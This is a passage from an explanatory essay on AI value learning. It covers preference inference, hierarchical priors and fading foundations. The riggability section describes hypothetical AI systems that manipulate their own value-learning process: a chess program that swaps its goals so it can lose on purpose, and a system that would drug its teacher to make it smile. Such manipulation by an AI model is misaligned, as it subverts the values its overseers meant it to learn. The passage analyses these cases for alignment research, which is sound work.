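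Watching her in more varied situations can correct the value prior if the designers have narrowed the possibilities to two, that she is afraid of the machine or that she is proud. A woman who is afraid of the machine should still take a nurse's arm. Suppose she has a 90% chance of taking it if she is afraid and a 40% chance if she is proud. If she takes it three times, the odds go from 3:1 in favour of pride to almost 4:1 in favour of fear. But she might also put independence first and be too polite to turn a nurse away. That explanation fits everything she has done, and a learner that gives it substantial weight again can't tell from her behaviour whether she puts independence first.

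### Any values can fit any behaviour

Researchers have long known of a milder ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes it for the case where the observer already has the right human model. Even with unlimited data, more than one reward function then fits the behaviour. For example, adding a bonus for entering the garden and subtracting it on leaving, with an adjustment for the delay, would not change the resident's best choices.

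Rawat and Rust (2026) find in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists who infer preferences from choices face the same problem. Economics and inverse reinforcement learning still get useful results. The paper's best example is Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to learn what travellers want from a route and improved the quality of its recommendations by 16–24%. Such methods work by assuming that people choose more or less rationally, which is reasonable for someone driving to work.

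Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that assumption. They modelled a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner, which is a human model in the sense used here, turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes.

1. An observer sees the person's behaviour, but neither the planner nor the reward function.
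2. Suppose the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Further observation then has nothing to add.
3. A planner and a reward function fit the evidence if the planner, given that reward function, produces exactly this behaviour.
4. For every reward function, some planner fits. One can always take the planner that produces this behaviour whatever reward function it receives.
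5. The evidence therefore rules out no reward function at all.

Step 2 makes this worse than the ordinary ambiguity about the reward function. Watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments can remove much of that ambiguity, but here the observer has already seen every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also use an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever an assistant does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst loss any assistant could cause.

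### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

Like the no-free-lunch theorems for learning, this argument treats all hypotheses alike, and the usual answer is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simplicity doesn't rule out readings that seem absurdly complicated, such as that someone who eats, sleeps and visits her daughter secretly hates all three. They describe three degenerate pairs, each of which fits any behaviour perfectly.

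| Planner | Reward function | What an assistant that believed it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Keep her doing exactly what she does now |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Try to stop her from doing it |
| Ignores the reward and produces her behaviour anyway | 0 for everything | Anything, since nothing matters to her |

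Complexity here is the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair of planner and reward function. Suppose the shortest description of the resident's behaviour takes 1,000,000 bits. For any pair that fits, running the planner on the reward function reproduces her behaviour and might take 50 bits of extra code, so no such pair can be shorter than 999,950 bits. Turning her behaviour into one of the degenerate pairs might take another 100 bits, so each of these pairs needs at most 1,000,100 bits, which is within 150 bits of the shortest pair possible.

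A sensible reading also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large they are. If that takes 10,000 bits beyond those needed to describe her behaviour, a prior that halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit favours a degenerate pair by at least 2 to the power of 9,900 to one. No observation can reverse this, because every pair fits her behaviour perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the degenerate pairs are among the simplest. They conjecture that a sensible reading is much longer, and argue for this from how people behave. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to contain many facts of this kind. People also disagree, across cultures and within them, about what counts as a mistake, so a person's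 behaviour alone doesn't determine which sensible reading to write down.

Another part of the result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we take any sensible reading, reverse the sign of its reward function, and replace its planner with one that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the two reversals cancel. The behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

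Both parts assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations like reversing a sign are short. As with Solomonoff's prior, someone could invent a language that favours the desired answer, but they would need to know that answer already. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered penalising long running times, or measuring the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function, but neither change removes the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but a mixture that uses one pair in some situations and another pair elsewhere could still meet that requirement.

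### Learning people's biases instead of assuming them

If a wrong model of human behaviour leads a system to infer the wrong values, perhaps the system could learn that model as well. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They illustrate the problem with a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline after several late nights because they underestimated the work. A system that assumes the student strongly prefers immediate pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

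Shah and colleagues simulated six kinds of people moving around small grids in which some squares gave rewards and others penalties. One kind was fully rational, one was short-sighted, and two were over- or underconfident about where a move would take them. The other two valued immediate rewards too highly, but the naive kind gave in to temptation while the sophisticated kind planned a detour around it. Adding a noisy version of each made twelve kinds. A neural network then learned how each simulated person planned, and the researchers used it to infer what the person wanted.

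Because of the impossibility result, the method needed extra assumptions. One was that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, but this does not determine the sign of the reward. To determine the sign, one version of the method was given the true rewards in 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. Another version relied on the assumption that people are close to rational, and started with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner.

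The table shows what share of the maximum reward an ideal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred values, averaged over the twelve people.

| Method | Reward earned |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Assume the person is rational apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| Learn the biases, with known rewards for most examples | 89.5% |
| Learn the biases, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
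| Learn the biases without either aid | 2.6% |

Learning the biases was better than assuming the wrong ones. The method in the last row earned almost nothing but predicted behaviour best, so anyone choosing a system by its predictions would have picked the one with useless values. For the fully rational person, this method predicted 72.4% of moves in new grids, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from a rational planner.

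The network also planned imprecisely. When the person was rational, an exact planning program earned 98.1%, while the network with access to most of the rewards earned 86.9%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases. That conclusion seems too pessimistic for noisy people, since the exact program earned only 8.7% with someone who was rational apart from noise. But all twelve people were simulated, and nobody can give a system 7,000 examples of real people whose values are already certain.

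Later work has looked at how accurate a human model needs to be. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that a small worst-case error in the human model can make the inferred reward function arbitrarily wrong. They also found reasonable conditions under which the error in the reward function grows only in proportion to the error in the human model, so improving the model improves the inference. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard human models can tolerate. They doubt that anyone will ever build an error-free human model, except perhaps for very narrow tasks.

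Biases can even make values easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a rational person who walks away from a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards she prefers, so an observer can't infer her preference from her path. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, which lets an observer infer her preference, but only if the observer knows she is an optimist.

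*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like. An observer who assumes only that a person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero can eventually learn from her behaviour which option is best, but not by how much. An observer who assumes that she follows a particular random rule, taking better options more often, can also infer the size of the difference from how often she chooses each option. Suppose a resident spends 73% of her afternoons in the garden and 27% in the lounge. Under that rule, the garden is worth one unit more to her than the lounge, or half a unit more if her choices are half as noisy, and her afternoons alone don't show how noisy her choices are.

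*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) similarly holds that how much an evaluator's feedback reveals depends on what the designers assume the evaluator believes about the AI's behaviour. If several sets of values remain possible, the paper suggests that designers might choose among them using prior knowledge of what human values are like, so the choice would again depend on a value prior.

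Researchers still fit values and biases together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) did so for language models that were supposed to act on particular preferences. The joint fit predicted new choices better than assuming the models pursued those preferences perfectly, and better than fitting preferences alone. The results of Shah and colleagues are a reason not to treat better prediction as proof that the fit correctly separated preferences from mistakes.

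### When the learner can steer what it learns

A system that acts while it learns can also influence its own evidence. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child who takes a parent's word on a career. Suppose the child can expect a score of 10 after adopting a banker's values and 1 after adopting a doctor's, and knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who wants the highest final score will ask the mother. The child has chosen the answer by choosing whom to ask, though the process looks like learning because the child begins unsure and ends with an answer.

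The child would ask the mother even if doing so lost a point under both sets of values, because asking her would still score 9 and asking the father would score 1. Yet by both the banker's and the doctor's values, the child would have done better to ask the father and keep the point.

Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. A process is unriggable if the agent's choice of actions can't change the average of the reward functions it might end up with. In symbols, this sum must be the same for every policy π, meaning every way of choosing actions:

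Σ P(h | π) × e(h)

Here h ranges over the possible complete histories of actions and observations, and e(h) is the average reward function the agent would hold after h. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, the child's process is unriggable, because each career has a probability of one half whichever parent the child asks.

An AI can still have a reason to manipulate a learning process that is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that will be assigned a side by coin toss and given the goal of winning with that side. Before the toss, the program can swap the goals, so that it will want its opponent to win. The goal is still equally likely to be a win for White or a win for Black, so the process is unriggable. But the program will swap the goals, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

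They therefore define a stronger condition. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the probability of each reward function, and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | w) × P(w | h)

R is a reward function and w ranges over the possible worlds. The child's process meets this condition if the parents always agree, because either parent's answer then reveals the same fact. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse also holds for average reward functions if the set of possible worlds is large enough.

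In a small simulation, an agent that knew both parents would say "doctor" never asked either of them, for the same reason that Armstrong's agent, split between cakes and killing, didn't ask its programmers. It still gave each career half the weight, and it pursued the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the doctor's values. A corrected agent, which used the answer the mother would have given under a fixed default plan, scored 0.9. The correction works because the agent's actions can't change what would have happened under that plan.

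An uninfluenceable learning process can still learn the wrong thing. *Learning and manipulating learning*, an essay about this research, describes two guards, one of whom always lies. A system that asks one of them at random what people want, and takes the answer as true, is uninfluenceable even though it asks the liar half the time. A reader commenting on the essay adds the example of a system whose permanent goal is to make its teacher smile. It can't influence that goal, but it has an incentive to drug the teacher.

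The designers have to supply the term P(R | w), which connects facts with values. It serves as the human model, and observing the world doesn't test it. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must settle a great deal in advance. This is a problem for anyone who wants a value prior to stay revisable, because if the staff can change the assistant's prior next year, the assistant may gain by influencing them.

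### What people can add

Armstrong and Mindermann still think it might be possible to learn human values. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. By the theorem, people can't have got this ability from observed behaviour alone, so they must share some assumptions beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small number of them would let a machine infer the rest from data.

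Some of these assumptions could concern how people think. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who is betting as if he has an excellent hand. She matches his bet. She may want his money, or she may be in love and want him to win, which in this hand are opposite goals. She wants the money if she is betting on the odds her own strong cards give her, and wants Bob to win if she is betting because his confidence makes her expect to lose. An observer who could follow her reasoning could tell which goal she has, but only if they already knew which of her thoughts were about cards and which were about Bob.

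The assistant can learn more easily by asking the resident why she refuses its arm. Suppose people answer such questions truthfully nine times in ten. If she says that it frightens her, the odds go from 3:1 that she is proud to 3:1 that she is frightened, a change that a thousand refusals couldn't produce. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* lists reliable statements of preference, experiments and justified restrictions on the possible worlds as ways to avoid the limit it proves.

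*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does something similar for models that score a chatbot's answers. People's choices between pairs of answers can't determine both an answer's average rating and how much its ratings vary, so the paper adds two judgements about each answer on its own: whether its rating exceeds a lower threshold, and whether it exceeds a higher one. If the ratings follow a bell curve, with 84% above 0 and 50% above 1, then the average and standard deviation must both be 1.

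But a statement is also behaviour, so the "nine times in ten" is part of the human model, and someone still has to decide which answers to believe. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people who rate AI outputs often have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot, particularly about values. Removing the most inconsistent raters from the data changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

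People can supply information that behaviour leaves out, which is consistent with the theorem. That information may also be easier to defend than a value prior. For example, a nurse might have no idea what share of residents put independence first, but still know that most of them can say why they refused a helping arm.

### Learning the prior from people

The most developed proposal for getting such knowledge into a machine is *Learning the prior*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2020). It starts from a set of past questions with known answers and a set of new questions that matter more. Normally, one would train a neural network on the past questions and let it answer the new ones. How the network generalises to the new questions then depends on its implicit prior, which comes from its design and training and may be nothing like what a thoughtful person would expect.

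Christiano would rather have people generalise from past questions to new ones. A person could study all the past questions if there were few of them, but nobody can study billions. His scheme therefore summarises their lessons in a text, Z, which might contain a few pages of assumptions, estimates and rules of thumb.

1. People read a proposed Z and judge how plausible it is before seeing any data. This gives Prior(Z).
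2. People take Z as true and say how likely each possible answer to a question is. They do this for a sample of both past and new questions.
3. A network, f, learns to imitate the judgements from step 2, so that it can make them in much larger numbers.
4. A search looks for the Z that maximises log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y | x, Z), where the sum runs over the past questions x and their known answers y.
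5. The network answers the new questions as people would if they accepted the winning Z.

Suppose people give one text about the care home a prior probability of 1/10 and another 1/1000, and both are scored on a thousand past questions. The first averages a log score of −0.60 per question and the second −0.58. Adding the natural log of each prior gives totals of about −602 and −587, so the second text wins because the evidence outweighs people's initial preference for the first.

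ESRogs, a commenter on the essay, objected that the problem returns "at one remove", since the network that imitates people has a strange prior of its own. Christiano replied that this network only has to handle questions like those it trained on, because people can judge as many randomly chosen new questions as they like. Networks do well on such questions. People have already done the difficult part, generalising from old questions to new ones, and the network only fills in the gaps between their answers.

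Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, pointed out that the reply doesn't cover rare failures. Suppose each answer has a one-in-10,000 chance of being catastrophic, and people check 1,000 answers before the network gives 10,000 more. The checks have about a 10% chance of catching a catastrophic answer, but there is a 63% chance of at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that random checks guarantee only average quality, and that rare failures need a separate remedy. On this view, people at least know which answers are good. The title of *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) suggests that the network's own tendencies matter in practice.

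A few pages also can't hold everything a large network learns from billions of examples. Christiano suggested a much longer Z, perhaps a whole library, which people would consult with the help of other AI systems. *Notes on Learning the Prior* reports that about a year later, Christiano thought Z would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network that the scheme was meant to replace. Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, thought Z would likely end up being that network's weights. People would then have to judge the plausibility of something close to the network itself, which few could do by reading it.

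The scheme also needs a model of the person. Christiano at first treats the person as an oracle for a reasonable prior, and says that researchers will have to relax this assumption later, as in any other method that learns from people. The assumption matters a great deal for questions about values. If one text describes the residents as proud, another describes them as frightened, and both predict the records equally well, the search will select whichever text people found more plausible at the start.

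## Whether higher levels matter less

Christiano's scheme depends on people's first judgements of plausibility, and every other method so far has also left somebody a choice to make. A designer may still hope to put that choice where it does little harm. If the care home assistant needs an arbitrary number, perhaps it should go at the top of a hierarchy of priors with many levels, as far as possible from the assistant's conclusions about the resident.

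### Good's woolly probabilities

The statistician I. J. Good thought that nobody has perfectly sharp probabilities, and in 1952 he used probabilities of probabilities to help sharpen them. He granted that these judgements become vaguer, or "woollier", at each higher level, but claimed that "the higher the type the less the wooliness matters" (a type is a level). He still held this view when he wrote a history of the method for *Bayesian Statistics* (1980), edited by Bernardo, DeGroot and colleagues, with the proviso that the calculations must not become too complicated.

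The two designers who disagreed about whether to start at 90% or 20% on "safety first" might know only that the weight on the 90% prior lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The probability of "safety first" would then lie between 0.41 and 0.69, a narrower range. Good suggested measuring vagueness by dividing the highest odds by the lowest. By that measure, vagueness falls from 5.4 for the weight to 3.2 for the probability.

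Good argued that the method must often be robust, because otherwise vagueness at the highest level would stop scientists from agreeing as often as they do. This is weak evidence, since scientists may agree because they have plenty of data or the same training. The philosopher Isaac Levi joked that Good would go on adding levels "until he gets tired". Good answered that he stops when he guesses that another level would take more effort than it is worth.

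His work on estimating proportions supports the claim better. Suppose ten residents have made their priorities plain. Six put safety first, four put independence first, and none cares most about not being a burden. A standard estimate of how common each priority is adds k imaginary residents to each group:

(n + k) / (N + tk)

Here n is the number of residents in the group, N is the total and t is the number of groups. Statisticians had proposed setting k to 1, to 1/2 or to 1/t. For "not a burden", these choices give 7.7%, 4.3% and 3.0%, so the largest estimate is about two and a half times the smallest.

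Good was convinced the answer was to go up a level and put a hyperprior on k. If the three values of k get equal weight, the estimate after seeing the ten residents is 5.0%. If k = 1 gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, it is 5.6%. Reasonable people could disagree about those weights without changing the estimate much.

Commenting on Good's history, the statistician Morris DeGroot thought he agreed with the claim, and mentioned a related result he had proved with Prem Goel. Their theorem is about how much a learner learns about each level from the evidence, whereas Good's claim was about how much the top level affects the learner's conclusions. A small model shows how the two are related.

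### One walk and three levels

Suppose the assistant wants to know how long a resident likes to walk. Her preference, θ, varies around the average for her home, φ₁. That average varies around the national average, φ₂, and the designers have guessed that the national average is near some number m. She then goes for a walk that lasts x minutes. With ten minutes as the unit, and a variance of one at every step, the model is

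x ~ N(θ, 1), θ ~ N(φ₁, 1), φ₁ ~ N(φ₂, 1), φ₂ ~ N(m, 1)

where N(a, b) is a bell curve with mean a and variance b. The variances add up from the top, so φ₂ has a variance of 1, φ₁ of 2, θ of 3 and x of 4. After the walk, the best estimate of each quantity moves from m towards x by that quantity's share of the variance in x:

E(θ | x) = m + ¾(x − m)

E(φ₁ | x) = m + ½(x − m)

E(φ₂ | x) = m + ¼(x − m)

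Raising m by 1 therefore raises the estimate of her preference by only 0.25, but it raises the estimate of the home's average by 0.5 and of the national average by 0.75. The table gives the estimates after a 40-minute walk. Its last column gives the mutual information between the walk and each quantity, which is how much seeing the walk reduces uncertainty about that quantity on average.

| | Estimate if m is 20 minutes | Estimate if m is 30 minutes | Information from the walk |
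|---|---|---|---|
| Her preference | 35 | 37.5 | 1.00 bit |
| The home's average | 30 | 35 | 0.50 bits |
| The national average | 25 | 32.5 | 0.21 bits |

Good's claim holds here. The designers' number has less effect on the assistant's conclusion about the resident than on its conclusion about the country. With nine steps between m and her preference instead of three, raising m by 1 would raise the estimate of her preference by only 0.1.

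m loses influence because the prior is wider, and adding levels is only one way to widen it. Averaging over φ₁ and φ₂ gives a marginal prior of N(m, 3) for her preference, and designers who used that prior directly, with no levels above it, would get the same 35 and 37.5 minutes. If they kept all three steps but gave each a variance of one third, the marginal prior would be N(m, 1), and raising m by 1 would raise the estimate by 0.5, just as it would with a single step of variance 1.

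A wider prior also makes it easier for a fluke to mislead the assistant. If 20 minutes was a good guess and the 40-minute walk was a fluke, the assistant gives that walk more weight under N(m, 3) than under N(m, 1).

### What the evidence teaches about the top

The information in the last column of the table falls from 1 bit to 0.21 as the levels rise. Cozzi (2010), in *Hierarchical Models and Information Measures*, derives this pattern from the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Write I(x; θ) for the mutual information between the evidence and her preference. The information that x carries about θ and φ₁ together can be split in two ways:

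I(x; θ) + I(x; φ₁ | θ) = I(x; φ₁) + I(x; θ | φ₁)

The vertical bar means "once the assistant knows". The home's average affects her walk only through her own preference, so once the assistant knows her preference, the walk can tell it nothing more about the home. The second term on the left is therefore zero, which leaves

I(x; θ) = I(x; φ₁) + I(x; θ | φ₁)

Mutual information is never negative, so the walk can't carry more information about the home than about her preference. In the example, the 1 bit about her preference consists of 0.5 bits about the home and 0.5 bits about how she differs from it. The same argument applies to every higher level.

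Goel and DeGroot also considered a broad family of measures of the distance between a learner's beliefs before and after it sees the data. They proved that for every measure in the family, and for any data, the distance shrinks at higher levels. Goel proved that when two learners see different data, their beliefs are closer together at higher levels. For example, if one assistant sees a 20-minute walk and another sees a 60-minute walk, their estimates of her preference will differ by 30 minutes, but their estimates of the national average will differ by only 10 minutes.

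As Cozzi notes, Goel and DeGroot also gave examples in which data give a learner more information about the second level than about the first. These examples use other measures of information, based on how much the data reduce some index of uncertainty, such as variance. Variance can produce such a result merely because of the units chosen. If the assistant records her preference in hours and the home's average in minutes, the variance of the home's average will fall by the larger number. Exceptions like that don't help designers, because changing the units gives the assistant no new information.

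The theorem is a problem for anyone who wants a value prior to be revisable. When designers move an arbitrary choice to a higher level, the choice has less effect on the assistant's conclusions about the resident, but her behaviour also provides less evidence for revising the choice. This happens because each added level puts more variation between the number the designers chose and her behaviour.

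Even if the assistant watched her on enough walks to know her preference exactly, it would learn only 0.29 bits about the national average, and m would still have two-thirds of the weight in that estimate. Watching everyone in her home until it knew the home's average exactly would raise the figure to 0.5 bits. To learn much more, the assistant would need to observe other homes, and with a fourth level for countries, it would need to observe other countries.

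An error in m also matters again as soon as the assistant starts work in another home. Suppose the designers guessed that the national average is 20 minutes, but it is really 40. After one 40-minute walk, the assistant estimates 35 minutes for this resident, which is close. But it estimates only 25 minutes for the next resident, because that is now its estimate of the national average.

DeGroot also agreed, in his comments on Good's history, that hierarchical models are important, but said that people often use them because they want to learn about the higher levels. For example, after measuring his own height, he might want to infer the heights of his father, grandfather and great-grandfather. Good replied that this was true to some extent, but that approximate values were good enough at those levels. Good's reply seems right for his statistical work, where he used the higher levels mostly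 to estimate something else. It is less convincing for an AI that is supposed to learn what people in general value, because the higher levels are what it is trying to learn.

### When the top decides the answer

In the walking example, the designers knew how much homes differ. Designers usually don't know this, so the spread needs a hyperprior too, and the choice of hyperprior can matter a lot when there are only a few homes.

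Suppose the national average is known, and each home's average is exactly ten minutes above or below it. Three designers want a neutral hyperprior for the spread between homes. The first gives equal weight to every value of the logarithm of the standard deviation, the second to every value of the standard deviation, and the third to every value of the variance, each over an enormous range. The table shows the value that the standard deviation has a 5% chance of exceeding, according to each designer's assistant.

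| Equal weight on | After three homes | After thirty homes |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the standard deviation | 29 minutes | 12.7 minutes |
| Standard deviation | 54 minutes | 13.0 minutes |
| Variance | 276 minutes | 13.3 minutes |

The designers' choice of hyperprior would make little practical difference after thirty homes. After only three, one of the assistants still gives substantial probability to homes typically differing by more than four hours in how long their residents like to walk, so it will rely much less on what it knows about other homes when it meets a resident in a new one.

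*Hierarchical priors*, part of the guide to Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian statistics, warns that wide tails in a hyperprior can affect the results too much, because a hyperprior often governs only a handful of quantities. It recommends putting as much real knowledge into a hyperprior as into any other prior. M. R. Novick, another commentator on Good's history, thought that fully Bayesian methods sometimes do worse than rough approximations because the prior at the last stage is hard to assess, so people use a flat one, which may give very poor results.

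This can go badly wrong in the example of the ten residents. Suppose the designers, trying to be fair, give equal weight to every k up to a million. That puts 99.9% of the weight on values above 1,000, which mean that all three priorities are almost equally common. Ten residents are too few to rule out such values, since even the best-fitting of the three proposed values of k makes the observed pattern only about five times as probable as an enormous k does. The assistant therefore concludes that about 33% of residents care most about not being a burden, compared with about 5% under the earlier hyperpriors.

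In the discussion that Bernardo and colleagues printed after Good's paper, Tom Leonard objected that even an arbitrarily small change to the hyperprior can substantially alter the results if it is far enough out in the tail. Good replied that he had known this for years, and suggested that it happens only with ridiculous hyperpriors. He added that anyone who gave up hierarchical methods for that reason should also give up Bayesian statistics, then the rest of statistics, and finally science and rationality.

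Good had a point, because priors at the lowest level can be ridiculous too. He avoided flat hyperpriors in his own work. He chose the hyperprior's shape carefully, set it by guessing a quantity he could think about, and found that moderate changes to his guesses made little difference. But equal weight on every value doesn't look ridiculous to someone trying to be neutral, and designers who think the top level hardly matters are probably the most likely to fill it in without checking.

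### A stack with no top

If the top level matters less as the stack grows, it might not matter at all in a stack that never ends. Savage thought that an endless hierarchy would be very hard to interpret. Peijnenburg and Atkinson replied in *An Endless Hierarchy of Probabilities* (2011) that such a hierarchy can still give a statement a definite probability, and they worked out the argument at length in their book *Fading Foundations* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017).

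The two candidate priors can illustrate it. The probability that a resident puts safety first is 0.9 if the cautious prior is right for her home and 0.2 if it isn't. Writing A for "she puts safety first" and B for "the cautious prior is right", we get

P(A) = 0.9 × P(B) + 0.2 × (1 − P(B)) = 0.2 + 0.7 × P(B)

The designers must now say how probable B is. Suppose its probability is again 0.9 if a certain study was sound and 0.2 if it wasn't. Whether the study was sound depends in the same way on whether its reviewers were competent, and so on. Each level multiplies the influence of everything above it by 0.7, so after ten levels the top has 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of its original influence. The table shows how far P(A) can vary if the designers can set the top probability anywhere from 0 to 1.

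| Levels above her | Lowest possible P(A) | Highest possible P(A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.340 | 0.830 |
| 5 | 0.555 | 0.723 |
| 10 | 0.648 | 0.676 |
| Endless | 0.667 | 0.667 |

As the number of levels grows, P(A) approaches 0.67 whatever value anyone assigns to the top level. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this fading foundations. It is useful even with a finite stack, because a person can stop once further levels would make too little difference to matter. Here, thirteen levels are enough to determine P(A) to within one percentage point.

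Their result also answers David Hume's older argument that if every probability judgement is doubtful, and the doubt is doubtful too, the original probability must eventually shrink to nothing. That would follow if she could put safety first only when the cautious prior was right. The probability would then be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 and so on, which is 35% after ten levels and 0.5% after fifty. But she may put safety first even if the cautious prior is wrong, and the 0.2 allows for this at every level.

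The top level's influence fades faster when the levels are more loosely connected. In the book's main example, a bacterium has a certain trait with probability 0.99 if its mother had it and 0.04 if she didn't. Each generation therefore keeps 95% of the previous one's influence, and the first ancestor's influence takes ninety generations to fall below 1%, compared with thirteen levels in the care home example. If each level logically guarantees the next, the influence never fades, however long the chain is. So if a designer adds a thousand levels that each copy the setting from the level above, the top level still fully determines the setting at the bottom.

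Some chains, which Atkinson and Peijnenburg call exceptional, have connections that strengthen so quickly on the way up that the top's influence never fades completely. For instance, if successive levels keep 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on of the influence above them, the top keeps more than half of its influence no matter how many levels there are.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg distinguish fading from the "washing out" of priors, in which a Bayesian learner's starting prior usually matters less and less as it sees more informative data. In the care home, the top level faded before the assistant had observed anything. The assistant had learned nothing that could correct the designers, and its answer came from the 0.9 and 0.2 they had supplied at each level.

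The loose connections also mean that evidence about the resident barely changes the top level. Suppose there are ten levels, the designers give the top statement a starting probability of 50%, and each level affects the resident only through the level below it. If the assistant then learns for certain that she puts safety first, that probability rises to 51%, and if it learns for certain that she doesn't, the probability falls to 48%.

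### Where the 0.2 and the 0.7 come from

The general formula for the limit is short, as William Roche's review of *Fading Foundations* shows. If each statement has probability α when the next one up is true and β when it is false, the limit is

β / (1 − α + β)

The top level doesn't appear in this formula, so the answer depends only on α and β. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, it is 0.67. If the designers had used 0.95 for α, it would have been 0.80, and if they had used 0.1 for β, it would have been 0.50. A small mistake in α or β has a large effect because the chain repeats it at every level. Using 0.95 at the lowest level alone would have raised the answer only to 0.70.

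An example from Atkinson and Peijnenburg shows this dependence. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had argued that if all you ever have is a 0.9 probability that there is a 0.9 probability, and so on without end, you know effectively nothing about the original statement. Atkinson and Peijnenburg reply that its probability is 0.75. To get that figure, they had to decide how probable each statement is when the one above it is false, which Rescher hadn't specified. They chose 0.3 for the sake of argument, and correctly say that the reasoning works for any other value above zero and below 0.9. But the answer would have been 0.50 with a value of 0.1, and 0.86 with a value of 0.6. They showed that an endless stack can have a definite answer, which Rescher denied, but he could fairly reply that his own stack still doesn't have one.

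Another critic, Andrew Cling, argued that an endless chain of reasons justifies nothing if it is entirely made up. Someone who dislikes the answer 0.67 can write down a different chain, with conditional probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 at every level, and get 0.33. Atkinson and Peijnenburg accept that this is mathematically possible, but reply that people who want to know about the real world can't choose these probabilities freely, because they come from observation and experiment. For example, a laboratory can count how many daughters of bacteria with the trait also have it. If somebody doubts one of the numbers, it can become the subject of a new chain, and the original chain grows into a network. They show that the foundations fade in networks too.

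Roche thinks the book is excellent, but says that it shows how to get more justification from justification one already has, and doesn't explain where the conditional probabilities get theirs. Atkinson and Peijnenburg say openly that they assume there is a real world whose facts can support some probabilities, and that they aren't trying to refute a sceptic.

That is a reasonable assumption about bacteria, but it helps the assistant's designers less. At the lowest level, 0.9 and 0.2 are the shares of residents who put safety first in two kinds of home. Researchers could estimate these shares by studying many homes, but they would have to infer what residents valued from their refusals and requests, so the estimates would depend on a human model.

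The next level up is even harder to measure. To find out how often the cautious prior is right when a study is sound, researchers would need many such studies, and would have to know which were sound and which prior was right in each case. A few levels higher, it is unclear what they would count. The designers would have to choose those numbers by judgement, and if they use 0.9 and 0.2 at every level, they have chosen 67% for the resident, even if they never calculate it.

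## Regresses of standards in choosing values

A value learner also needs a rule for turning its probabilities into actions, such as opening or locking a door. So far the care home assistant has always used Armstrong's formula, which selects the action with the highest probability-weighted score. The designers chose that formula too, and a reasonable person might prefer a rule that gives more weight to the worst outcome when a resident is frail. If the assistant is unsure which rule is right, it needs another rule for acting under that uncertainty, and it could be unsure about that one as well.

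Philosophers call this the metanormative regress. The proof that a stack of priors reduces to a single prior doesn't resolve the regress, because the proof relies on averaging, and whether to average is now one of the questions the regress raises.

### The argument, premise by premise

Tarsney's *Metanormative Regress* states the problem in terms of norms, principles that sort options into permissible and impermissible. A first-order norm takes account only of an agent's beliefs about ordinary facts. A second-order norm, such as Armstrong's formula, also takes account of beliefs about what is valuable or right. A third-order norm takes account of beliefs about second-order norms, and so on.

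An internal norm applies only to agents who believe strongly enough in the norm or in its verdict on their case, while an external norm applies to agents whatever they believe about it. The argument concerns an idealised agent that has unlimited computing power and consistent probabilities but can still be mistaken about right and wrong.

1. An agent may rationally choose an option only if some true norm permits it and the agent's beliefs bring the option within that norm's scope.
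2. Suppose that all norms are internal, and that the agent gives some probability to a rival norm of the same order that forbids the option. The norm that permits the option then doesn't apply, unless a true norm of a higher order permits the option in light of this doubt and itself applies to the agent.
3. So an agent with such doubts at every order up to the tenth, say, needs a norm above the tenth order, and must have no such doubts at that order.
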